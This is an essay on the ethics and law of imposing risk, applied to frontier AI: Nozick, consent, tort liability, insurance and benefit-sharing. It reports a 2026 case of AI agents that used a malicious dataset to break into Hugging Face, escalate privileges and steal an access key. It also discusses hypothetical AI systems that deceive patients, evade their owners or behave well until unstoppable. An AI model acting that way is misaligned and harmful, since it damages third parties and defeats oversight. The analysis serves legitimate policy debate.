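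Nozick rejected such a rule partly because some injuries may be beyond compensation, with death the hardest case. He also thought the price would be unfair. Suppose a firm would pay up to $1,000 to run a cable across a garden, and the owner would accept anything from $200. If they negotiate, they will settle somewhere in between. If the firm may dig first and compensate later, it pays $200 and keeps the $800 gain. A court could try to work out what price they would have agreed on, but Nozick thought the best way to discover it was to let them bargain.

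Nozick's most original argument is about fear. A man who hears that someone slipped outside a house, broke an arm and won $2,000 may think the victim was lucky. He would feel differently if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000." He would spend the month jumping at noises behind him. Nozick thought the fear would remain even if the stranger promised $500 more than full compensation. Most of the people who are afraid will never be attacked, so they will receive no compensation. A system that permits such attacks therefore harms many people besides the victims, which gives the public a legitimate interest in forbidding them. By contrast, a car owner who knew that someone might take his car, and would make up for every inconvenience, would not spend the month in dread.

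Nozick recognised that fear might be a weak foundation. People who grew up among frequent random attacks might learn to tolerate them, so fear would not deeply explain why societies forbid attacks. The argument also gives odd results when the public knows little about a danger. A laboratory that hid alarming test results would cause less fear than one that published them, so on this argument alone people would have less reason to stop the first. Nozick did not always rely on fear. In his next chapter he imagined an independent who used a very unreliable method of deciding guilt, such as reading tea leaves. Nozick thought others could stop the man even if he did this only once in ten years and caused no general alarm.

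### Which risks others may forbid

Although Nozick objected to paying compensation afterwards, he did not forbid every boundary crossing that lacks consent, because consent is sometimes impossible to get. Nobody may know in advance who the victim will be, or finding and asking that person may cost more than the act is worth. His example is someone who has taken a six-month vow of silence in a monastery. When an act frightens nobody, brings large benefits and cannot realistically wait for consent, there is a case for allowing it and compensating afterwards. Nozick admitted that he had no precise principle for how large the benefits must be, and that calling them "great enough" was little help without some social mechanism for deciding.

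Probability makes the line even harder to draw. One proposal is to multiply the chance of a harm by its severity and treat an act as violating a right if the result reaches a fixed limit. Suppose a death counts as a million units and the limit is ten. A one-in-a-million chance of killing someone comes to one unit and is allowed, but a one-in-ten-thousand chance comes to a hundred and is not. Nozick saw that his own tradition could not use this method, because natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. A limit low enough to forbid stealing a pin would probably also forbid an ordinary drive, which carries a small chance of killing someone. Raising the limit to allow the drive would also allow the theft.

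Small risks also add up. A thousand acts that each give a woman a one-in-a-million chance of death together give her a chance of about one in a thousand, though no single act is risky enough to frighten her. Nozick thought that people may group together to stop such a total from becoming dangerous, but he could not say which of the acts should stop. A society might decide that railways are valuable enough to allow and that Russian roulette on strangers is not, even if the revolver had so many chambers that it was no more dangerous than the trains. Someone would need the authority to make that decision, and Nozick thought that a group limited to its members' individual rights would lack it, because no individual may choose which of the neighbours can carry on. He rejected the idea that a person's rights might depend on the agreement of 51 per cent of the others, writing that "no individual's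 rights are of this form".

The same difficulty arises when there are several frontier developers, because each can claim that its own model adds little to a danger its rivals have already created. Under Nozick's reasoning, the public can object to the total danger but has no way to decide which company must stop.

Nozick described three policies for a single risky act. People could forbid the act and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody is hurt. They could allow it if the person responsible compensates those actually injured, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the danger, injured or not. He thought the third policy fairest, but expected that calculating and delivering so many small payments would be hugely expensive. Ferretti, in *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, gives a qualified defence of paying everyone exposed and argues that it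 may have practical advantages too.

A ban also harms the people it restricts. An epileptic might drive all his life without hitting anyone, so forbidding him to drive seriously disadvantages him for the sake of others' safety. Nozick asks on behalf of the people in danger, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?", but he thinks the driver has a claim too. Under his principle of compensation, people who forbid an act that only might cause harm must make up for the disadvantage they impose, for instance by helping with the cost of taxis. They owe nothing to a man who wanted to play Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who wanted to use a cheap but very dangerous process near their homes.

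Nozick first tried to separate these cases by asking whether the activity is a normal part of almost everyone's life, as driving is. But the answer depends on how we describe the activity, since playing Russian roulette is also a way of having fun and using the dangerous process is also a way of earning a living. So he asked instead whether the ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable option but has other profitable ones is not disadvantaged in this sense.

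A frontier developer barred from training the riskiest models would probably receive nothing under this test, because it could still sell less dangerous software and its engineers could find other work. The owner of a small business might have a better claim if the ban left her with no way to earn a living. The principle also discourages needless bans, because people who gain little safety from a ban will not want to pay the compensation they owe to those it disadvantages. Nozick said he was not completely comfortable relying on a principle whose details he had not worked out.

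### Setting a limit

Many later philosophers have looked for the line that Nozick could not find. The simplest suggestion is that people have a right only against risks above a certain level. A one-in-six chance of death is clearly above it, and a careful driver's risk is below it. This fits ordinary judgement, but its defenders must explain why the level is not slightly higher or lower. Some versions let the level vary with the benefits, so that an ambulance driver may take a risk that a delivery driver may not. A bystander's protection then depends on how much other people gain by endangering her, but a right is supposed to protect her against that kind of calculation.

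One can also avoid numbers by asking how carefully a person acted. Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, defends a right against risks that others impose negligently, recklessly or intentionally, and a liberty to act in any way that does not impose such risks. A driver who watches the road and keeps to the speed limit would not violate this right, so the paralysis problem disappears. But somebody has to decide how much care is enough. Drivers have a century of shared experience, while AI developers are building systems that nobody has built before. A company might take every precaution known to its industry and still expose strangers to more danger than they would tolerate.

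Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that the problem lies in the whole Lockean approach. Lockeans usually favour leaving businesses alone, but their principles are extremely strict about pollution, because even smoke that settles on a neighbour's wall crosses the border of her property. Consistent Lockeans would therefore have to restrict many activities that they have traditionally defended. The same principles may be too lenient about risks that do no damage in the end. If a badly run chemical plant happens not to explode, its owner has not damaged the neighbours' property. Railton thought this leniency should particularly trouble anyone who believes that Lockean rights express Kant's respect for persons, since gambling with a neighbour's life hardly shows respect for her, even if she survives.

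Nozick's remarks on pollution illustrate the difficulty. He would allow an airport to make noise if the benefits to passengers exceed the costs to nearby homeowners, and he thought it fairest for the passengers to pay those costs. This is sensible, but it lets the airport cross a homeowner's border without her agreement, at a price she did not set. Nozick had objected to such prices in his general discussion of compensation.

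Railton considered ways to amend the theory and found that they generally raise more problems than they solve. Perhaps the best reply is that natural rights were never meant to be so exact. They establish that a person may not poison a neighbour, and each community then settles by custom or law how much smoke counts as poisoning. Communities already settle the details of property boundaries this way. The reply is reasonable, but it means that individual rights alone cannot determine which risks a society should allow.

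### Paying for the exposure

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, kept the strict right that others not impose risks of harm on us, but argued that they may infringe it when enough good comes of doing so. They then owe compensation. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin, but he should pay for the window. A driver may drive, but she owes something to the people she endangers. Too little good comes of what the man with the revolver does to justify the risk, so he wrongs the sleeping stranger even if the chamber is empty.

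McCarthy had already applied similar reasoning to liability. Under standard theories, a person owes compensation only if he caused harm. If two drunk drivers run the same red light and one of them hits a cyclist, only that driver has to pay her, although the other was just as reckless. In *Liability and Risk* (1996), McCarthy proposed that liability should depend centrally on the risk a person imposed, which would make the two drivers' liability more similar.

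Compensating people for risk would create a very large number of debts. A commuter who passes 5,000 people on her way to work would owe each of them a minute sum, and many of them would owe her something in return. If she had to pay before setting out, the paralysis problem would return, because the bookkeeping would be impossible. If she had to pay only after an accident, the people she had endangered without injuring would get nothing, even though she had infringed their rights too. The bookkeeping is easier when one company imposes a large risk on a whole population, since there is only one debtor, but the company might not be able to afford the debt.

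### Exchanging risks

The American legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people would agree, without any payments, to a system that lets them impose normal risks of death on one another, because each gains the freedom to pursue their own ends. Someone who accepts the danger from his neighbours' cars, for example, may drive his own. Nozick objected that some people die before they can benefit from this arrangement. A child killed by a car never receives a benefit comparable to the driver's, and the fact that every adult also faced such risks as a child does little to make up for that.

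The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave the idea a stricter form, most fully in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He presumes that nobody may expose another person to danger unless the exposure is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's own advantage. Someone who never drives still benefits from ambulances and deliveries, so she may have reason to accept the risks of traffic. A factory that made a whole country richer by poisoning one village would fail Hansson's test, despite the gain to society as a whole, because it would not work to the villagers' advantage.

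The main difficulty is deciding what to compare a risky activity with. Traffic benefits a pedestrian if the alternative is a city with no vehicles, but she might be much better off with slower cars and more trams. A company can nearly always find some alternative that makes its project look good for everyone. The comparison is especially important for advanced AI because there is little exchange of risks. Most people do not expose an AI company's staff to any danger like the one the company might create for them, so the case for accepting the risk has to rest on how the technology would benefit the public.

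That benefit differs from person to person. An early launch of superintelligence could pass Hansson's test for the seriously ill woman described earlier but fail it for the healthy young man, who would do better to wait, and a developer cannot launch the system for her alone.

### Risk as a loss of safe options

John Oberdiek, an American philosopher of law, tried to explain why someone exposed to a risk has a complaint even if no harm follows. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), he argued that a person who imposes a risk narrows another's autonomy by taking away safe options. If a walker crosses a field where someone has hidden traps and misses them all, the walker is unhurt but had fewer safe paths to choose from. Oberdiek still thought a risk acceptable if the person imposing it could justify it to each of the people exposed.

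This account fits a worldwide danger well in one respect. The walker could choose another field, whereas a person who fears an uncontrolled superintelligence has nowhere safe to go. The account fits the sleeping stranger less well. *What's Wrong with Risk* (2019) raises the objection most sharply by supposing that the world is deterministic, so that earlier events had already fixed every outcome. When the man spun the cylinder, the laws of physics would then have settled that the chamber would be empty. Sleeping there would have been safe, so it is hard to see which safe option the stranger lost. The same objection applies to the view that being at risk is itself a harm.

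Oberdiek can reply that risk depends on the evidence available when a person acts, and the man with the revolver had no evidence that the chamber was empty. This explains why he acted recklessly, but not fully how his ignorance could reduce the options of someone who was asleep. Oberdiek's account is more persuasive when people know about a danger and have to plan around it, as when a family decides not to buy a house below an unsafe dam.

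### One chance in a million for eight billion people

These theories mostly assess risk for one exposed person at a time. This can miss the difference between two acts that each give all of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death. In the first, a company adds a chemical to the world's food that kills one person in a million, depending on some separate fact about each person's body. In the second, the company runs an experiment that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody and is otherwise harmless.

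The expected number of deaths is the number of people multiplied by each person's risk, or

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

This holds for both versions because the calculation does not depend on whether the deaths would happen together, but their likely outcomes are completely different.

| | Chemical in the food | Worldwide experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
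| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Most likely result | About 8,000 deaths | No deaths |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99.9999 per cent |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The chemical would almost certainly kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people, while the experiment would kill either no one or 8 billion.

A theory that forbids risks above a fixed level must treat the two acts alike, because each person faces the same probability of death from either. The same is true of a theory that requires the company to pay each person in proportion to their chance of death. The rule that only actual harm violates a right distinguishes the two acts, but perhaps treats the wrong one as worse. Under that rule, using the chemical would almost certainly violate the rights of about 8,000 people, while running the experiment would almost certainly violate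 nobody's.

Someone could defend treating the experiment and the chemical alike. A woman who cares only about her own survival has no reason to prefer one over the other, and a company can give her the same justification for both. One might even prefer the experiment as fairer, because everyone would share the same fate, whereas the chemical would leave 8,000 families grieving while billions of other people lost nothing.

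But people care about more than their own survival. If the chemical killed a mother, her two children would almost certainly live. The chance that all three would die is one in a million million million. In the experiment, that chance is one in a million, because whatever killed her would kill them too. She would also lose everything else she expected to outlast her, such as her friends, her town and any work she had left for others. A theory that starts from individuals can account for this difference if it includes what each person stands to lose as well as the probability of death.

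Other losses are harder to assign to any individual. After the chemical had killed 8,000 people, the survivors could ban it, learn from the mistake and compensate the victims' families. Nobody would be left to do any of this after a failed experiment, and there would be no later generations. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* supports giving weight to this difference through the principle that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. The principle is attractive for extreme cases, but it needs to apply only above some minimum probability. Otherwise almost any new technology could fail it, since someone can usually imagine an irreparable disaster.

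The difference also affects Nozick's policies. If the company has to compensate only people who are injured, it might face 8,000 claims over the chemical, but it would never have to pay for the experiment, since a failure would leave nobody alive to claim. If it had to pay everyone in advance for being exposed to the risk, at $10 each, it would owe $80 billion in both cases.

A good theory should therefore distinguish the two acts, but it does not follow that the experiment is always worse. Someone who gave no weight to future generations might reasonably prefer a tiny chance of catastrophe to about 8,000 certain deaths, while someone who valued humanity's survival for its own sake would probably choose the opposite. Rights against personal injury cannot settle that disagreement, because both people accept the same rights.

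### Why one person cannot consent alone

Consent would resolve most of these difficulties if it were available. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), an article in the libertarian Cato Journal, discussed nuclear reactors, dams, toxic pollutants and laboratories that hold dangerous organisms. It asked when a danger has been imposed on people and when they have accepted it. In familiar cases of acceptance, a miner takes a dangerous job for higher wages, or a patient agrees to an experimental treatment. These choices count as consent because the miner could have worked elsewhere and the patient could have refused. Either could have avoided the danger without stopping anyone else from accepting it.

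Nobody can decline a worldwide risk in this way. If the young man refuses to accept an early launch of superintelligence and the developer goes ahead, his refusal does not protect him. If the developer respects his refusal, the launch stops for everyone, so he has also decided for the sick woman who wanted it.

Unanimous agreement is practically impossible among so many people. Even if only one person in a billion would reject a proposal, about eight people would refuse in a world of 8 billion. If people decided independently, the chance that nobody would refuse is about 0.03 per cent. A few might also withhold their agreement in the hope of being paid for it. Infants and people who have not yet been born cannot agree to anything.

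People also cannot each set their own level of protection against a danger that everyone shares. The Stockholm University project proposes that the strength of a person's right against risk should depend on their own attitude to risk, so that a cautious person has stronger protection than a daring one. This could work for a doctor who treats patients separately, but with a shared danger, the most cautious person on Earth would set the limit for everyone else.

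A strict libertarian can accept that result. The young man did not give the sick woman her disease, and he violates no right of hers by refusing to let someone endanger him. When the risk is large, his refusal is close to the self-defence that Nozick allows against Russian roulette. But if one refusal can stop an act however small the danger, a single objector can shut down a railway or a power station, and the paralysis problem returns.

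To avoid this, others must sometimes be able to overrule the objector. This could be done by majority vote or by a rule that requires nearly everyone to agree. Either would let a group expose a person to danger against their will.

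## Making developers pay for the risks they impose

Governments could let developers decide whether to build AI but make them pay for the danger they impose on everyone else. This would avoid both giving every bystander a veto and letting a majority overrule bystanders. A company would not need permission, but it would lose money on any project whose expected harm to outsiders exceeded its expected profit. Libertarians who distrust regulators often accept this approach to factory smoke, and it extends naturally to risk.

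Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, illustrates the problem with a bet in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview. A company has a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion from a new model and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth about $50 billion to the company. The danger can be valued using the figure of about $10 million that American regulators count for each life a rule would save. They infer such figures from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a danger that would kill one of them, together they would pay $10 million to save one life. At that value, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of those deaths would cost $80 billion. Unless the model brings outsiders large benefits, the company would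 profit from a bet whose expected harm to the world exceeds its expected gains.

### Harms that a court can price

Tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts, is the main body of law that makes people pay for accidents. Courts usually award compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the victim's full loss. A driver who expects to pay if she injures a cyclist has a reason to put her phone away. Under the negligence standard, she pays only if she was careless. Courts often apply strict liability to unfamiliar or unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so the person responsible pays no matter how careful they were.

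*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability America's default mechanism for governing frontier AI development. Weil thinks liability suits AI because nobody in government knows how to make an advanced system safe. A safety rule has to specify what developers must do. Under liability, a company that expects to pay for accidents has to work out how to prevent them, and it knows more about its own models than Congress does.

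Lawsuits can make developers pay large sums when the victims are easy to identify. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors and publishers over nearly 500,000 books that the company had taken from pirated collections. The court could list the books and work out whom to pay, and the settlement provides about $3,000 for each one. Reason's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026) opposes the settlement on the grounds that it could make models worse and more expensive.

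A court could also put a price on a more worrying injury from the same month. Over a weekend, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents got in with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system, then gave themselves wider privileges and moved through its internal network. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 of their actions. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agents were running on its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, during an internal test with the models' safety refusals turned down.

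Hugging Face could document what the breach cost it in staff time, outside help, repairs and lost business, as companies do after ordinary burglaries. OpenAI's own costs give some idea of the scale. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation used 3 million hours of processor time, which experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also found that its agents had breached four other services.

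A court would have to decide whether OpenAI was responsible. Forlini thinks the law is unclear about whether the agents count as an extension of the company. The law firm Clyde & Co expects responsibility to stay with whoever develops, deploys or controls such a system (*When AI Becomes the Threat Actor*, 2026). Some security researchers blame OpenAI's engineers for failing to isolate the test properly. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* suggests that if those researchers are right, OpenAI owes an apology rather than a fund. In a negligence case, though, an engineer's mistake would make it easier for the victim to win damages.

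Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has asked it to publish the agents' complete records and give $100 million worth of computing power to people building defences. According to a Russian account of his CNN interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he said that a company of about 200 people has neither the resources nor the desire for long court battles with the largest AI developers. Liability deters developers only if someone brings a case, and small firms may prefer to stay on good terms with a much larger company in their industry.

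A public interest law group sued OpenAI that September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). American courts often dismiss suits by plaintiffs who were not injured themselves, so such suits may not replace a claim by the victim.

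### Why lawsuits fail for catastrophes

People are judgment-proof when they cannot pay the damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell showed that such people will ignore any liability beyond what they own, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this point to start-ups selling AI legal advice. Suppose a developer has $50 billion. An accident that did $50 billion of damage would ruin it, and so would one that did $5 trillion. The developer therefore has no financial reason to spend anything on reducing the damage from $5 trillion to $50 billion.

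Insurance raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Weil says liability policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion, an amount insurers might feasibly cover. The richest technology companies could pay that much without insurance. But an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, and Weil writes in Noema that a company facing that bill would have no reason to care how much more harm it did.

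Causes can also be hard to prove. If a terrorist uses a chatbot while making a weapon, the victims' families may have to show that he would have failed without it, which is hard if he could have used a textbook or a rival's model instead. One company may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third sold it. Most American states would let the families collect full damages from any one of the companies found responsible, but the families would still have to show that the model contributed to the deaths. Weil thinks causation is easier to show for AI than for climate change, because a particular system does the damage. That is true of the Hugging Face breach, which left thousands of records, but less true of a company that starts a race and makes its rivals careless. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that the law cannot sensibly hold that company liable for the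 harm its rivals then cause.

After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or be paid. Developers would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but far less than if they also bore everyone else's losses. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. If he is right, ordinary liability works best for the smaller share of the expected harm.

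### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for a potential catastrophe while they can still pay, when their systems cause smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. Courts would do this by adding punitive damages to the victim's compensation. He lays out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, using the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The patients can sue for their injuries. The accident also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people and might have done something far worse.

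Each patient's share of the punitive damages would be

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm from disasters that nobody could compensate, given what the developer knew or should have known when it released the system. *C*ₚ is the harm to this patient, and *C*ₜ is all the harm that courts can compensate. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against her kind of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve her expected injury also halve that risk, *E*ₚ is 1; if they cut it by only 10 per cent, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure for all the injuries.

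Suppose that releasing the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, *N* is $80 billion. If the patients' injuries total $40 million, a woman who suffered $2 million of harm accounts for a twentieth of that total. She would receive $4 billion on top of her compensation if her injury had an average link to the catastrophe. If the developer made minor deceptions rarer without reducing the danger of extinction, *N* would not fall, and the remaining patients would divide the same $80 billion.

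American courts would have trouble making such an award. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. In this example they would be 2,000 times the compensation. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout adds that small accidents resembling a catastrophe may be hard to find, and doubts that such indirect and noisy penalties would make developers more careful. Weil replies that juries need not be accurate as long as they do not err mostly in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. This reply would be more convincing if near misses were common, because with only a handful of cases, one jury's mistake could bankrupt a careful company or let a reckless one off.

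Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing accidents without preventing catastrophe. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would respond by giving heavy weight to the link between the two. But without an accident there is no lawsuit, however heavily the formula weights that link. A system clever enough to behave well until nobody could stop it might give no warning, and Weil accepts that liability works poorly against such risks.

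The punitive damages could be too large to collect. A company with $10 billion of insurance and no other assets could cover its share of an extinction risk only up to one in 8 million. Weil would therefore require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase. He included this requirement, along with strict liability, in the framework he presented at Harvard College (2026). He expects insurers to restrain executives who dismiss the danger, since their companies would still have to persuade a cautious outsider to cover them. The insurer would not pay for extinction either, so its caution about that risk would depend on whether courts awarded huge sums for near misses.

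The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a simpler penalty for what AI researchers call "foom", a sudden explosion in the abilities of a system that improves itself. Hanson's *Foom Liability* argues that for every case in which such a system escapes control and kills everyone, there are probably many in which it tries and fails. He would make owners strictly liable for those failures, require them to insure, and set damages at

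*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ.

*H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose *M*, a fixed amount above zero, and *F*, a number above 1. In this formula *N* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
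- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Hanson did not set values for *M* and *F*. The agents met three of his conditions: they acted by themselves, could do many kinds of work and stole an access key. If the harm to Hugging Face were $5 million, *M* were $1 million and *F* were 3, damages would be $162 million. Delangue told Forlini he was "not really sure" why a frontier lab would not constantly watch its agents' records. If a jury found that OpenAI had monitored them negligently, that would be a fourth condition, and damages would triple to $486 million.

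Hanson wanted a formula so that judges and juries would have less discretion. Weil objects that several of the conditions are matters of degree, and that Hanson has no good reason to weight them equally. Weil's own formula matches the danger more closely, but it depends on quantities that nobody yet knows how to estimate. A legislature might reasonably prefer a cruder rule that companies could predict. Hanson later added that most of the extra money should go to a much wider group than the victims, which would avoid giving one patient billions.

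Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, said of Hanson's plan that "if this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." A reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, recommends requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author at first thought the plan amounted to a near-total ban on general AI, but came to see it as a modest improvement on any pause or ban that governments were likely to adopt.

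The United States has required the owners of nuclear reactors to carry insurance since 1957. After a serious accident, all of them must pay into a common fund, up to a legal limit. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) draws on this precedent for AI losses that are catastrophic but still insurable. For larger losses, he proposes the government as insurer of last resort, though he notes that governments couldn't pay damages for extinction either.

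### Paying everyone in advance

In a 2023 argument addressed to strict libertarians, Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that AI developers should pay before anything goes wrong. In his view, a person who gambles with other people's lives, keeps the winnings and cannot cover the losses is taking something from them, much as a thief does. Ordinary insurance would not help, because an insurer would sell a cheap policy against the end of the world, knowing that nobody would be alive to claim. Soares instead proposed "apocalypse insurance". Despite the name, the developer would be buying each person's permission to put them at risk. A large enough payment would make the person prefer the money to the safety, and the developer would still profit if the project were valuable enough.

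The price depends on the risk and on the value of what might be lost. At $10 million for a life, a 1 per cent risk of death is worth

$10,000,000 × 0.01 = $100,000 a person,

or $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. That is roughly what the American economy produces in a year, and it leaves out the rest of the world. It is probably too low even for Americans, because the $10 million comes from choices about tiny risks. Someone who would accept $100 for a one-in-100,000 chance of death might want much more than 1,000 times as much for a one-in-100 chance.

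The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached a smaller figure in the comments under Soares's post. He took a 0.38 per cent risk that AI would cause an apocalypse by 2100 and valued the world at 20 years of its economic output. With output at about $100 trillion a year, the calculation is

0.0038 × 20 × $100 trillion = $7.6 trillion,

which comes to about $100 billion a year in 77 equal payments. He called this a vast underestimate, since it gives no value to human life. Counting 8 billion lives at $10 million each would make the bill 40 times larger.

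Alexander took the 0.38 per cent from superforecasters, people with excellent records in prediction contests. They made the estimate in a 2022 tournament, before the release of ChatGPT, and nobody had tested such forecasters on forecasts reaching to the end of the century. Specialists in the same tournament put the risk at 3 per cent, which would raise the yearly payment to about $780 billion. Alexander had earlier estimated 33 per cent, as he recalls in *The Extinction Tournament*, and at that level developers would owe about $8.6 trillion a year. Insurers can price house fires from records of past fires, but no such records exist for an apocalypse. One commenter argued that without such data a probability only describes somebody's state of knowledge, so there is no correct number for a contract to use.

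An official would have to choose the number. Another commenter pointed out that strict libertarians want a few clear rules because they expect official power to grow, whereas this scheme would punish people for harm that officials only predict. A government could use the same power against activities it disliked. A third commenter imagined officials forbidding homosexuality on the grounds that God might send a hurricane. Others answered that people should pay for real externalities, not invented ones, and that courts would have to tell them apart. That answer is right but incomplete, because it requires courts whose judgement the losing side respects, and even specialists disagree about AI.

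Some libertarians would deny that developers owe anything for the risks they impose. Murray Rothbard, an American economist who wanted to abolish the state, argued in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) that people may use force only against a threat that is palpable, immediate and direct, because vague future threats could excuse any tyranny. His rule would limit officials' discretion, but it would also prevent them from stopping a reckless laboratory until the danger was immediate, which might be too late.

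Even if people agreed on the probability of harm, they would not all accept the same price. One commenter said they would take a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, which values their life at about $6 million. They added that no amount would be enough if they already had $50 million. One such person could block the project if everyone had to agree. A court could set the price instead, but that person would then be forced to sell their safety, and Nozick objected to forced sales even for something as minor as a cable across a garden.

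Soares allowed developers to pay partly with a share of the value their technology might create, though he saw difficulties. Alexander thought this made the plan almost worthless. If OpenAI planned to keep 10 per cent of the universe after building superintelligence and give humanity the rest, it could settle its debt by giving up one more percentage point. That point would be worth far more than $100 billion, but giving it up would not reduce the danger. Yet if developers had to pay in cash, the fee might prevent a project with a 0.38 per cent chance of destroying the world and a 99 per cent chance of creating a permanent utopia. On Alexander's figures, anyone with a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year, and he was unsure whether that was absurd or fair.

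Soares replied that he had not meant to offer a finished policy. He was arguing that exposing people to losses one cannot cover is "an indirect form of probabilistic theft", and that payment must be made in advance if the accident would kill everyone. The objections to his scheme mostly do not refute this argument. A debt of uncertain size is still a debt, and the possibility that it might run to trillions is a reason for caution. However, the argument does not establish how much a government should charge, and Soares himself doubts that the world could organise the payments. He favours an international halt enforced by states, which he describes as a last resort.

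### A share of the benefits

If nobody can pay in advance, developers might instead owe something afterwards to everyone they endangered. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so they write that fairness norms require her to receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well". They address this argument to anyone who gives weight to fairness, and ask for "a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing" for everyone exposed. They do not say that the shares must be equal, or that sharing the benefits makes the risk permissible.

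Bostrom and colleagues extend the idea into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments should consider compensating people for the chance of harm, especially when the victims would be dead or the culprit unable to pay. They warn that most inventors capture only part of the good they do, so a law that charged them for every risk without crediting them for benefits to others could discourage useful work, as Alexander's utopia also illustrates. They think such a law might create worse incentives than ignoring both the risks and the benefits.

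Benefit-sharing would be cheap if superintelligence made the world as rich as its supporters hope. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 per cent of world output could give every person $40,000 a year, once the economy had grown to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. An equal income would also avoid a flaw in pricing risk by what people will pay for safety. Poor people can afford to pay less, so the girl's life would be priced below a New Yorker's.

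A promise to share the benefits of AI is worth most to a person exposed to its risks if she can enforce it. By the time there was money to share, the developer or its government might be far more powerful than anyone trying to enforce the promise. She would also receive nothing if the project failed and killed her, so the benefits would have to be large enough to make the risk worth taking from her point of view. Under benefit-sharing, as under every other scheme for making developers pay, someone else decides whether the risk is worth it for her.

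## The case for a democratic decision

Even if developers paid for every risk they created, somebody would still have to decide whether the girl in Azerbaijan should face those risks. Supporters of collective self-government think the public should decide. They differ on who counts as the public and how much of AI development should be put to a vote.

### Reasons for giving everyone a say

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle assumes that everyone's interests count equally and that people defend their own interests more reliably than anyone else does. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies it to software that already helps decide who gets a loan or a university place, and concludes that people need power to shape such systems as well as a right to complain about the results.

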